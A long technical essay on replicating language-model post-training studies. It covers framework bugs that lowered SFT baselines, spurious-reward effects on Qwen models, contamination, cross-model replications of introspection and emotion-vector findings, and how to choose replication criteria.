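*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds a stronger model's solution to the trained model's own attempts. It reported that LUFFY beat the standard pipeline by 1.9 points on maths and 16.1 on other tasks, with 59% of the computing time. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) introduced Prefix-RFT, in which the model finishes solutions that a stronger model began. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) introduced HPT, which fine-tunes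 on a worked solution when most or all of the model's attempts fail and uses reinforcement learning otherwise. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT averaged 52.7 on six maths benchmarks, against 46.5 for the standard pipeline. Two more methods, ReLIFT and SRFT, were also reported to beat the standard pipeline.

In April 2026, Alexis Limozin and colleagues reported that the standard pipeline beat all five methods on maths once they fixed its SFT stage. They traced the weak baseline mainly to two software bugs.

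#### The optimizer bug

A full batch of training examples often needs more memory than a graphics processor has, so the software splits it into micro-batches. It should compute a gradient for each one, add the gradients and then update the model once. DeepSpeed can save more memory through CPU offloading, which moves the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory. According to *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the repair Limozin contributed to DeepSpeed, the offloading code copied the gradient only for the first micro-batch and effectively dropped the later gradients. Limozin and colleagues' paper instead describes the lost ones as those from the intermediate micro-batches. On either account, with eight micro-batches, most of the examples in each batch had no effect on the model.

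Training didn't crash, and the remaining gradient still pointed in a useful direction, so the model improved, but less than it should have. The gradient norm, however, was much too small. After the repair, it matched the norm from both DeepSpeed without offloading and FSDP, a separate tool in the PyTorch library for training across several processors. A researcher could have seen the difference by switching offloading off for a few steps, without writing a second codebase.

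The bug came from DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, an earlier change meant to correct how the library added up gradients over micro-batches. Someone pointed out the bug in a comment on that change, but it was still in version 0.18.9, which Limozin and colleagues examined.

DeepSpeed's version 0.19.0 change list includes Limozin's repair and two others for lost gradients. One of those two, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, concerns the same offloading code, which in some configurations kept only the last of several gradients. Its contributor tested the repair by training a three-layer network and comparing the weights with those from a run without offloading. The largest difference was 0.002 before the repair and less than 10⁻⁸ after it. A replicator can run a similarly small test on her own training setup before using it to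 train a large model.

The other bug, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*, left the last micro-batch out of the average across processors. The resulting error, as a share of the gradient for one update, is

(number of processors − 1) / number of processors × 1 / number of micro-batches

With eight processors and four micro-batches, this is 7/8 × 1/4, or about 22%. Limozin and colleagues did not examine these two bugs, so there is no evidence that they affected the maths papers.

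#### The loss bug

OpenRLHF had a separate fault in how it averaged the loss. Each processor works on its own mini-batch, and these can contain very different numbers of tokens. OpenRLHF calculated the mean loss on each processor, and the training software then averaged across processors. Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 1,000 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0:

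mean of the two means = (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

mean per token = (10 × 2.0 + 1,000 × 1.0) / 1,010 = 1.01

In the first calculation, each token in the short mini-batch counts 100 times as much as each token in the long one. The fix is to add up all the losses and divide by the total number of tokens across processors. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* describes the same approach to token-level losses in another framework.

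A researcher may reasonably count every token equally or count every solution equally whatever its length, and OpenRLHF now offers both options for reinforcement learning. The faulty version did neither, because a token's weight depended on which other examples were on the same processor. How a program combines per-token losses into one number matters more than one might expect, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, so a specification should state which average to use.

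#### What the repairs changed

Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT stage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without each bug. They also ran it in verl, a separately written framework, using FSDP instead of DeepSpeed.

| SFT code | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Only the loss bug fixed | 49.1 |
| Only the optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
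| verl | 53.8 |

Fixing the optimizer alone recovered 5.1 of the 5.7 points. The close match with verl is good evidence that the repaired code is correct, since the two versions use different code for the steps that had been faulty. The match doesn't test the data or the scoring in the same way, because one team ran both versions.

With reinforcement learning added, the corrected pipeline scored 57.0, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy result. A shorter version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 still scored 55.6. Limozin and colleagues estimate that this shorter version used a little over half as much computation as LUFFY, although LUFFY had been presented as the method that needed less. SRFT still led on tests outside maths, with 62.5 against 59.9.

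The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where the corrected pipeline averaged 43.7 on five maths benchmarks and the best mixed-policy method, HPT, averaged 21.5. Three of the five scores compared with the pipeline's, including HPT's, came from the methods' original papers, which used a different prompt template. Limozin and colleagues ran the other two methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, themselves, but with only one seed each.

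A single seed can be badly misleading on a small test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) logs retracted claims from a series of reinforcement-learning experiments, including one that a number format called BF16 beat a more compressed one by 6.7 points on a 30-question maths exam. Over four seeds, BF16 was 2.5 points behind, and the difference wasn't significant. Seed variation of that size couldn't explain the gap of more than 20 points on Llama, especially since that gap is an average over five benchmarks, but it would matter more for deciding whether LUFFY or ReLIFT is better.

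These experiments aren't purely about elicitation, since Limozin and colleagues think SFT taught Llama mathematical knowledge it had lacked. But the same bugs could affect any elicitation study that fine-tunes on golden labels to find the ceiling, and a ceiling that is too low inflates gap recovered. For example, if the baseline is 20 and a method scores 47 without using the faulty code, lowering the ceiling from 54 to 48.3 raises gap recovered from 0.79 to 0.95.

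### Why the papers agreed with each other

Before April 2026, five groups had compared a mixed-policy method with SFT or the standard pipeline, and all five had found that mixing was better. Their baselines had much more in common than the number of papers suggests, so the results supported each other less than they seemed to at the time.

LUFFY's SFT baseline came from OpenRLHF, so both bugs affected it. Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines from LUFFY, and HPT copied its Llama SFT scores from the LUFFY paper, so these copied results add no new evidence about the baseline. The copied Llama scores average 7.1 on the five benchmarks that Limozin and colleagues used, while their corrected SFT averaged 33.9. The prompts also differed, so the bugs may not explain all of that gap.

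ReLIFT used LLaMA-Factory, which can run the same DeepSpeed code, so it may not be an independent check. ReLIFT's exact configuration isn't public, and HPT's paper gives few details of its SFT runs on Qwen, so Limozin and colleagues had to assume that the optimizer bug affected both. SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason: its learning rate was ten times lower than the others'.

HPT's SFT baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 44.5, lower than the 48.3 that Limozin and colleagues got with both bugs present, so the two bugs probably don't fully explain HPT's score. Differences in training settings, prompts or scoring presumably account for the rest.

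The chance of a shared error was high, so each additional paper added little evidence. Researchers also had little reason to investigate, because a low baseline makes a new method look better and a baseline that matches the published one looks correct.

The HPT team also reimplemented SRFT, working from the published description because the code wasn't public. Their version averaged 44.2, nine points below the 53.2 reported in SRFT's paper. The description may have omitted something important, the new version may have had a mistake, or the original score may have been too high. Nobody can tell which without the original code or logs. If the lower score is more accurate, the best mixed-policy result is HPT's 52.7, and the corrected pipeline's lead grows from 3.8 points to 4.3.

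*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the standard pipeline with several mixed-policy methods, and runs LUFFY, SRFT and HPT in HPT's codebase. Sharing a codebase prevents framework differences from favouring one of the three over another. But a fault in that codebase could affect all three, and the comparison would not reveal it.

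### Differences that are not bugs

Two correct codebases can produce different scores. This happens easily in elicitation because the methods depend on small details of how the model receives text and how the program reads the reply.

#### Prompts and tokens

OpenRLHF can format a question with the model's own template or with one the researcher writes. A base model may come with a chat template even though it has not been trained as an assistant, so two codebases may send it quite different text for the same question. Differences can also be as small as one character, like the stray space in ICM's prompts, so the replicator should print a few complete prompts from each codebase and compare them character by character.

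Identical text can still become different tokens. One program may join the question and answer before tokenizing them, while another tokenizes them separately and joins the results, which can change the tokens where the two meet. Tokens may also change when a program converts generated tokens to text and back. OpenRLHF avoids this second problem by passing the generated tokens directly to training. Comparing token IDs for ten prompts will usually expose either problem.

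#### Reading the answers

Scoring programs differ in what they count as an answer, as *A Sober Look* showed by comparing evaluation frameworks. A replicator can isolate the effect of scoring, without any new training or generation, by running both scoring programs on the saved outputs from both experiments. Suppose the original experiment scored 77% and the replication 71%. If the new program also gives the original outputs 71%, the scoring explains the difference. If both programs give the original outputs 77% and the new ones 71%, the models answered differently.

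#### Numerical mismatch

Two programs can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights and tokens, because computers round numbers and the rounded result depends on the order of the calculations. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) gives some causes: vLLM combines several matrix multiplications that Hugging Face's code may do separately, the two can calculate attention differently, and some generation software stores intermediate results at lower precision to save time.

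*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the effect in one sentence of Qwen3-8B's answer to a maths problem. The generation and training software used identical weights but gave clearly different probabilities for some tokens, and sometimes gave the highest probability to different tokens.

Numerical differences between implementations matter most in reinforcement learning, because most frameworks use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to learn from them. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) distinguishes two consequences. The gradient is biased, because the training software computes it as if its own version of the model had produced the attempts, when a slightly different version did. The finished weights are also tuned for the training software, although users will run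 them in the generation software.

A common correction weights each token by its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the generation software. If those are 0.50 and 0.40, the token counts 1.25 times as much. Small differences can also build up over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens were 0.1% more likely in one program, the whole answer would be 2.7 times as likely, though in practice many of the differences cancel out. The weighting helps with the biased gradient but not with the second problem, so the FP16 paper recommends removing the mismatch by using a number format that rounds more finely than the usual BF16.

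The mismatch can affect the final result. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, Bram Wasti and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K with generation and training calculations that matched exactly. The model learned in fewer steps and earned a higher reward than with the usual mismatched software, but training was 2.4 times slower. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also reports faster learning and higher rewards on GSM8K when the generation and training software match exactly, in this case for Qwen3-8B. Two correct reimplementations of an RLVR experiment could therefore get different results if they use different generation software.

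Some apparent mismatches come from settings rather than rounding. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sampling as a separate source, because a program that excludes unlikely tokens before choosing one may report different probabilities from the ones it used. A replicator can fix this by changing which probabilities the program reports, but rounding differences will remain unless both programs do their calculations in the same way.

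Rounding could affect ICM even though it involves no reinforcement learning. If "True" has a probability of 0.501 in one program and 0.499 in the other, the two searches will give that example opposite labels. Those labels then go into the prompts for later examples, so the searches may diverge further. Even correct code may therefore not produce identical labels. A better test is to give both programs the same fixed prompts and compare their labels. Rounding would produce disagreements on examples where the model is close to 50%, but if one program gives "True" a probability of 95% and the other chooses "False", there is almost certainly a bug.

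## Repeating the experiment on a different base model

Testing a second base model can reveal a quirk of the first only if the second lacks that quirk, so the replicator's choice of model matters more than how many she tries.

### Choosing the second model

Another size or version from the same family is the easiest choice and usually the least informative. Shao and colleagues, whose work on random rewards is the main case below, trained ten models and found that members of one family mostly behaved alike. Rewarding only incorrect answers clearly improved both the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a test on those two models alone would have suggested that the reward worked in general. A newer generation may not help either. Yan, Li and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026).

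A model from another developer is a better start, but its name may not show which other models were used to make it. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers written by DeepSeek's R1. This process, called distillation, can pass on the teacher model's habits and memorized answers. If a result first appeared in R1, finding it again in the distilled Llama would add little evidence for it.

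The second model also has to be good enough for the effect to be possible. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows in a small artificial setting that ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if a model never produces the behaviour that earns the reward. The replicator can check this by prompting or training the second model with golden labels. If even that doesn't raise the score, a failure of the method on this model would mean very little, and she should choose another one.

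Ideally the developer has also published the pretraining data, as the Allen Institute for AI has for its OLMo models, so that the replicator can search it for the test questions. A search for exact matches will miss reworded questions and questions with different numbers. If the data are private, the replicator can give the model the first part of each test question and check whether it completes the rest word for word.

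These requirements often conflict. OLMo2-7B has open data, but it scored only 9.0% on the MATH-500 test before any training, compared with 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same set-up. Using two models, a strong one from another developer and a weaker one with open data, is probably better than looking for one that meets every requirement.

### What to re-tune and what to keep fixed

A prompt that helps one model can hurt another. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its MATH-500 score by 15.0 points, but doing the same with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score by 21.6. Even a meaningless prompt can help. In Spurious Rewards, placeholder text beat every ordinary prompt in the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A replicator who reuses the first model's prompt may therefore be testing the prompt instead of the method.

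Training settings don't always transfer either. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained several models on random rewards. With one safeguard switched off, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at about step 150 when its gradients exploded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without the safeguard. The learning rate and the limit on answer length may therefore need new values. Methods that work on activations may also need a different layer and intervention strength.

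But every setting she adjusts gives her another chance to pick a value that scores well by chance. A reasonable rule is to tune the learning rate on the golden-label run, using questions outside the test set, and then use the same value for the method. She should search for a prompt as thoroughly for the baseline as for the method. She should leave the test questions, golden labels, scoring program, steps of the method and any reward unchanged, because changing any of these makes it a different experiment.

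Shao and colleagues trained all ten models with the same set-up, without tuning it for each one. This makes their comparison simple, but some models may have done badly because the settings didn't suit them.

### Random rewards: an effect that depended on the model

*Spurious Rewards*, which Shao and colleagues released in June 2025 and revised in February 2026, reports the best-known case of an elicitation result that changed with the base model. They replaced RLVR's usual reward for correct answers with other rules, including a coin flip.

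#### How GRPO turns rewards into training

GRPO scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question, using an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

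When a coin flip decides the reward, the advantage doesn't depend on the answer, and it averages zero for every answer. This is true even for a good model, because most of its unrewarded answers are correct, just like most of its rewarded ones, and the positive and negative advantages cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues think the remaining push comes from clipping. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one, and usually limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Under random rewards, once a token's probability passes either limit, only updates that move it back toward the allowed range still count. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a token that starts at a probability of 0.50 has limits of 0.40 and 0.60, and the upward and downward corrections roughly balance. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no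 probability can reach, so only the upward correction remains. As a result, tokens that were already very likely tend to become even likelier.

#### Results

Scores are accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, and changes are in points after 300 training steps.

| Model | Before training | Change with true rewards | Change with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | +29.1 | +21.4 |
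| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | +15.5 | no gain |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | about +7 | −6.4 |

The exact sizes of the gains are not very stable. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, one of the coauthors describes earlier results in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.6 points from true rewards, 19.8 from rewarding format alone and 15.8 from random rewards. In the paper, the model gained 13.8 points from format rewards and 21.4 from random rewards, which reverses the order of those two. The contrast between Qwen and the other families is much larger than these shifts.

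The true-reward column shows that OLMo2-7B could learn in this set-up, since it gained 15.5 points with correct rewards. Its failure to gain from random rewards therefore wasn't simply due to a broken training run.

Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods on their range of models. One, from Wang and colleagues, trains the model on a single example. The other, test-time reinforcement learning, trains the model on the test questions and rewards answers that match its own most common answer. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve models from other families. This could happen without a bug in either method, because researchers had developed them mostly on models that improve under almost any reward.

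### Why random rewards helped Qwen

#### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues' own explanation starts with the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes in most of its maths answers but cannot run. They compared this behaviour across models, then forced each model to begin its answer with the sentence about Python. All figures are percentages on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when forced to start with Python |
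|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

Using code correlates with better answers only in the two maths-specialised models. A model might choose code for easier questions, so forcing it to use code is a better test, and the result agrees with the correlation. Shao and colleagues found that, across the different rewards, 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from questions on which it switched from ordinary language to code. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, about 94% of the gain came from questions on which it stopped using code, which it had been using badly.

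They also trained models with an added rule that answers containing "python" earned no reward. Format rewards then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the explanation predicts. But rewarding incorrect answers still helped the model just as much on MATH-500, so writing code can't be the only habit involved, and less repetition may be another.

The same rule against code reversed the results for OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo. Its score fell when the reward was only for format or for incorrect answers. With code also forbidden, its score rose by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. A reward with almost no information about correctness can apparently help a non-Qwen model too, if it happens to discourage a habit that was hurting that model.

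#### The dispute over clipping

The habit explains what changes in Qwen's answers, but not why random rewards would change them. To test whether clipping was responsible, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, though training became very unstable and some seeds did well by chance.

Chen and colleagues copied the experiment's training settings but used the verl framework and its default prompt, and they got nearly the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score often improved when they trained without clipping and could decline when they trained with it. They found that clipping took effect at most 0.2% of the time, and calculated that its contribution to the update was at most about one seventeenth of the rest.

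Their calculation compares the sizes of the two contributions. The unclipped part is large but points in a random direction, so it could largely cancel out over many steps, while a small push in a constant direction would add up. I don't think the calculation settles much by itself, and the experiments conflict. Training is so unstable that finding out who is right would require many more seeds, with both prompts tested in both codebases.

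#### Contamination

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already seen the test questions. They gave each model the first 60% of every question, with no other prompt, and had it continue the text. The columns show how often the model reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
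| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when shown only part of each question. Some endings are easy to guess, which is why Llama manages a few, but guessing can't account for more than half. The drop to zero on newer tests is what we would expect if Qwen had memorised the older questions. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data in some form.

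Wu and colleagues tested whether memorisation explains the gains from random rewards by training on arithmetic problems generated with random numbers, which Qwen could not have seen. They used 700 problems for training and 300 for validation at each of two lengths, 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

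That is what one would expect if memorisation caused the earlier gains. But long sums with awkward fractions differ from competition problems in other ways: they are hard for the model, need little mathematical insight, and have long decimals as answers. If random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, they should help only where it already tends to be right. A better test would use ordinary maths questions that are not in Qwen's training data and on which it starts at 50% or more.

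Shao and colleagues' results on AIME are ambiguous in the same way. On the 2024 exam, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, written after the models' training cutoff, rewards that didn't use correct labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards had a clear advantage.

Yan and colleagues looked for memorisation inside the model. As training with spurious rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 questions, but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained Qwen into the untrained one, layer by layer, and concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer. Scaling particular neurons in those layers up or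 down raised or lowered the model's scores on contaminated tests.

Their way of choosing examples weakens this result. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question could also meet that condition because the model had started writing code or finishing its answer, so the circuit they found may have more than one function.

Yan and colleagues picked MinervaMath and MATH-500 because scores on those two tests changed most under spurious rewards. Yet in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen could complete almost none of MinervaMath's questions. Either the completion test misses some kinds of contamination or random rewards can produce large gains without it. The coauthor writing in Interconnects suggests a possible middle case, in which Qwen trained on the same questions with different numbers. This would fit Shao and colleagues' observation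 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story.

#### A baseline that was too low

Some of the 21.4 points may not reflect real improvement. Chandak and colleagues had already pointed out that the starting score was well below other published ones. Wu and colleagues identified the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends, as a cause. Qwen's base models had never trained on it, and adding it lowered their MATH-500 scores by roughly 20 to 28 points, but it made little difference to the instruction-tuned versions. Much of what looked like learning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the model adapting to the template, and its score after training only approached the score the base model already got without it.

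This also affects the comparison between model families, because a model that the evaluation handicaps at the start has more to regain than one it doesn't. Replicators should therefore measure every model's baseline with and without its template before comparing gains. A low baseline alone doesn't explain why random rewards would teach the model to perform well with the template, so this explanation has to be combined with one of the others.

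#### Later tests on other models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help strong models even without contamination. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Qwen's developers, improved steadily in early training on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker but may be just as contaminated, did not improve in the same way.

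The distilled Llama is a poor choice for ruling out contamination, because Chen and colleagues themselves write that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues disagree about the base model, where they found no real sign of contamination. The distilled Llama is also a reasoning model that writes long answers, and Chen and colleagues limited it to 8,192 tokens, so it could have gained points just by finishing sooner.

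Their mathematical argument is incomplete too. They define the damage from random rewards as the useful signal that correct answers lose, compared with true rewards. For a group of G answers of which c are correct,

expected damage = c × (G − c) / G

With 16 answers, this expression equals 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so random rewards do less damage to a strong model. But the same expression also gives the full signal that true rewards would have provided. Random rewards destroy all of that signal on average, and a strong model loses less only because it had less signal to begin with. This may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

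*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) raises a more direct objection. It takes two checkpoints of OLMo-2, versions of the model saved at different points in its training, and trains both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 paired runs, the two checkpoints produced different results. Both had the same number of correct answers rewarded, so that number can't explain the difference, and something in the model being trained must also matter.

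The choice of training questions can also affect the result. In its artificial setting, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that the effect of spurious rewards depends entirely on the range of prompts. Training with random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the model's output more random and ruined its abilities. This may not carry over to full-sized models, but it is a reason to keep the training questions the same when changing the model.

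Random rewards probably amplify whatever the model already tended to do. For Qwen on MATH-500, that included writing code, answering in the right format and recalling parts of the test, all of which raised the score. How much each contributed is still unclear, but the practical consequence is the same in every case. Shao and colleagues recommend testing a new reward on several model families and running a random reward alongside it as a control.

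### True rewards held across families

The benefit of training on correct rewards did replicate across base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OLMo2-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct all improved, though their developers and pretraining data differ. The gains ranged from about 7 points to 29.1, so a replicator who required the same gain on each model would have concluded that the replication failed.

Rewarding format alone did not produce much of OLMo2-7B's gain, so the model seems to have learned more than how to present its answers properly, though its low starting score might suggest otherwise. On Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never reached that level. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported across model families, but whether the training only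 elicits an ability or also adds to it could depend on the model.

### Findings first made on a closed model

Outsiders sometimes can't repeat an experiment on the original model. Researchers at Anthropic can read and change Claude's activations, but everyone else has to test the idea on an open model with new code. If that fails, they can't run the new code on the original model to find out why.

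#### Introspection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can notice a change to their own activations. He extracted a pattern of activity that represents a concept, added it to the model's activations during a conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before its own text could reveal the concept, name the concept, and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Pretrained base models didn't succeed, so a fair replication needed a post-trained model.

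An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the closest open match in size. The model had no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low strengths, it wrote normally and never mentioned the concept. At higher strengths, it named the concept, but its text broke down into repetition. Claude could name the concept and still write normally at a range of strengths in between, but a finer search on Llama didn't find such a range.

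The 400 trials are good evidence against an effect as large as Claude's at the settings they covered, but they could easily have missed a small one. They covered two concepts, five strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination. If the true success rate for a combination were 20%, the chance of seeing no success in 20 trials would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If it were 5%, the chance would be 36%. The researcher also had to compress the model's weights to 8 bits to make the run feasible, and used different injection software.

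Other attempts on open models had less negative results. Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but not identify it, which would fail Lindsey's strict test. Another group measured small shifts in the probability of the model's answers instead of reading its replies, and found a signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that was strong in the later layers and then dropped sharply before the output. So some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The replicator guesses that Anthropic's post-training explains the difference in results. This fits the evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic can test it directly.

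#### Emotion vectors

Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "emotion vectors", directions in its activations that correspond to emotions such as fear or calm. These vectors respond to situations that imply the emotion, and adding one to the activations changes which activities the model prefers. Anthropic's code was not public, so Hong wrote new code with an AI coding agent for *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He had the model write 205,200 short stories covering 171 emotions and averaged the activations for each emotion.

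Much of the finding replicated on the different base model. In 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the vector for that emotion responded most strongly. For 139 of the 171 emotions, the vector's response to an activity correlated at least moderately with how much the model preferred that activity.

The main causal effect was reversed in Llama. In Claude, the more closely an emotion was associated with liking an activity, the more adding its vector increased the preference for that activity, with a correlation of +0.85. In Llama, the correlation was −0.96, and only 3 of 35 emotions shifted preferences in the expected direction. Hong's table still counts the steering correlation as one of ten passes out of eleven, because his criterion used the correlation's absolute value.

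Hong suggests that Llama's safety training causes the reversal, because positive emotions made the model reject unsafe activities more strongly. But in his earlier trial on the same Llama model, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, steering had worked in the expected direction for all 10 emotions he tested. The model's safety training was the same both times, so something in the larger experiment must have contributed.

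The shifts in Llama were also tiny. Both studies measure preferences with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the vector for "blissful" raised Claude's ratings by 212 points on average, while adding "content" lowered Llama's by 4.6. Hong attributes the smaller shift to Llama's narrower range of ratings, about 690 points against Claude's 2,500. Even after adjusting for the range, Claude's effect is nearly 13 times as large. With effects as small as Llama's, a different choice of layer or strength might change the sign, and checking that on Llama would take far less work than trying a third model.

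## Deciding whether the result replicated and finding the cause of a difference

In Hong's emotion-vector replication, a reversed steering effect counted as a pass. Most criteria are better than that, but even sensible ones can lead to different conclusions from the same scores. A replicator therefore has to choose the criteria before seeing any results, and needs a plan for finding the cause if the two experiments differ.

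### Why the criterion comes first

*The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* points out that researchers have no agreed quantitative definition of a successful replication. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found 50 measures in the literature, each suited to a slightly different question.

The choice of criterion can change whether a result counts as replicated. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers and judged the results by 13 criteria. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. Part of this spread arose because some criteria applied to only a subset of papers, though most papers could be judged by most criteria.

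Someone who sees the scores first can nearly always find a respectable criterion for replication that gives the answer she hoped for, and she may not notice she is doing it. Writing the criterion down beforehand prevents this. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) is a good model. It registered its hypotheses, the smallest effects of interest, the possible verdicts and the rule for when to stop collecting data. It also froze its code before the first confirmatory run, and it lists every later departure from the plan.

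They filed the plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry that records the date. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, published a hash of each plan instead. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can check that the plans match their hashes, but they have to trust the authors about the dates.

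### Four criteria, one replication

Suppose the original experiment had a baseline of 60%, a method score of 90% and a ceiling of 92%, and the same three scores on the second model are 62%, 78% and 80%. If each score comes from 1,000 test questions and the scores are treated as independent, the method's gain over the baseline is 30 points in the original experiment, with a standard error of 1.8, and 16 points on the second model, with a standard error of 2.0.

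| Criterion | Outcome | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Both gains are positive | Yes |
| Same sign and statistically significant | The new gain is 8 standard errors above zero | Yes |
| Original gain inside the new 95% interval | 30 is outside the interval of 12 to 20 | No |
| Gap recovered of at least 0.8 | 0.89, against 0.94 originally | Yes |

The same-sign criterion is too weak to use alone. A method that does nothing will pass it about half the time.

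Also requiring the replication to be statistically significant gives the criterion that *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) describes as standard in large replication projects. Whether a replication meets this criterion depends heavily on its statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. With 10,000 test questions, a gain of 3 points would pass easily, even though it is a tenth of the original gain. With too few questions, a real effect will often fail. If the original result only just reached significance and its estimate of the effect was exactly right, a replication with the same number of questions would reach significance only half the time.

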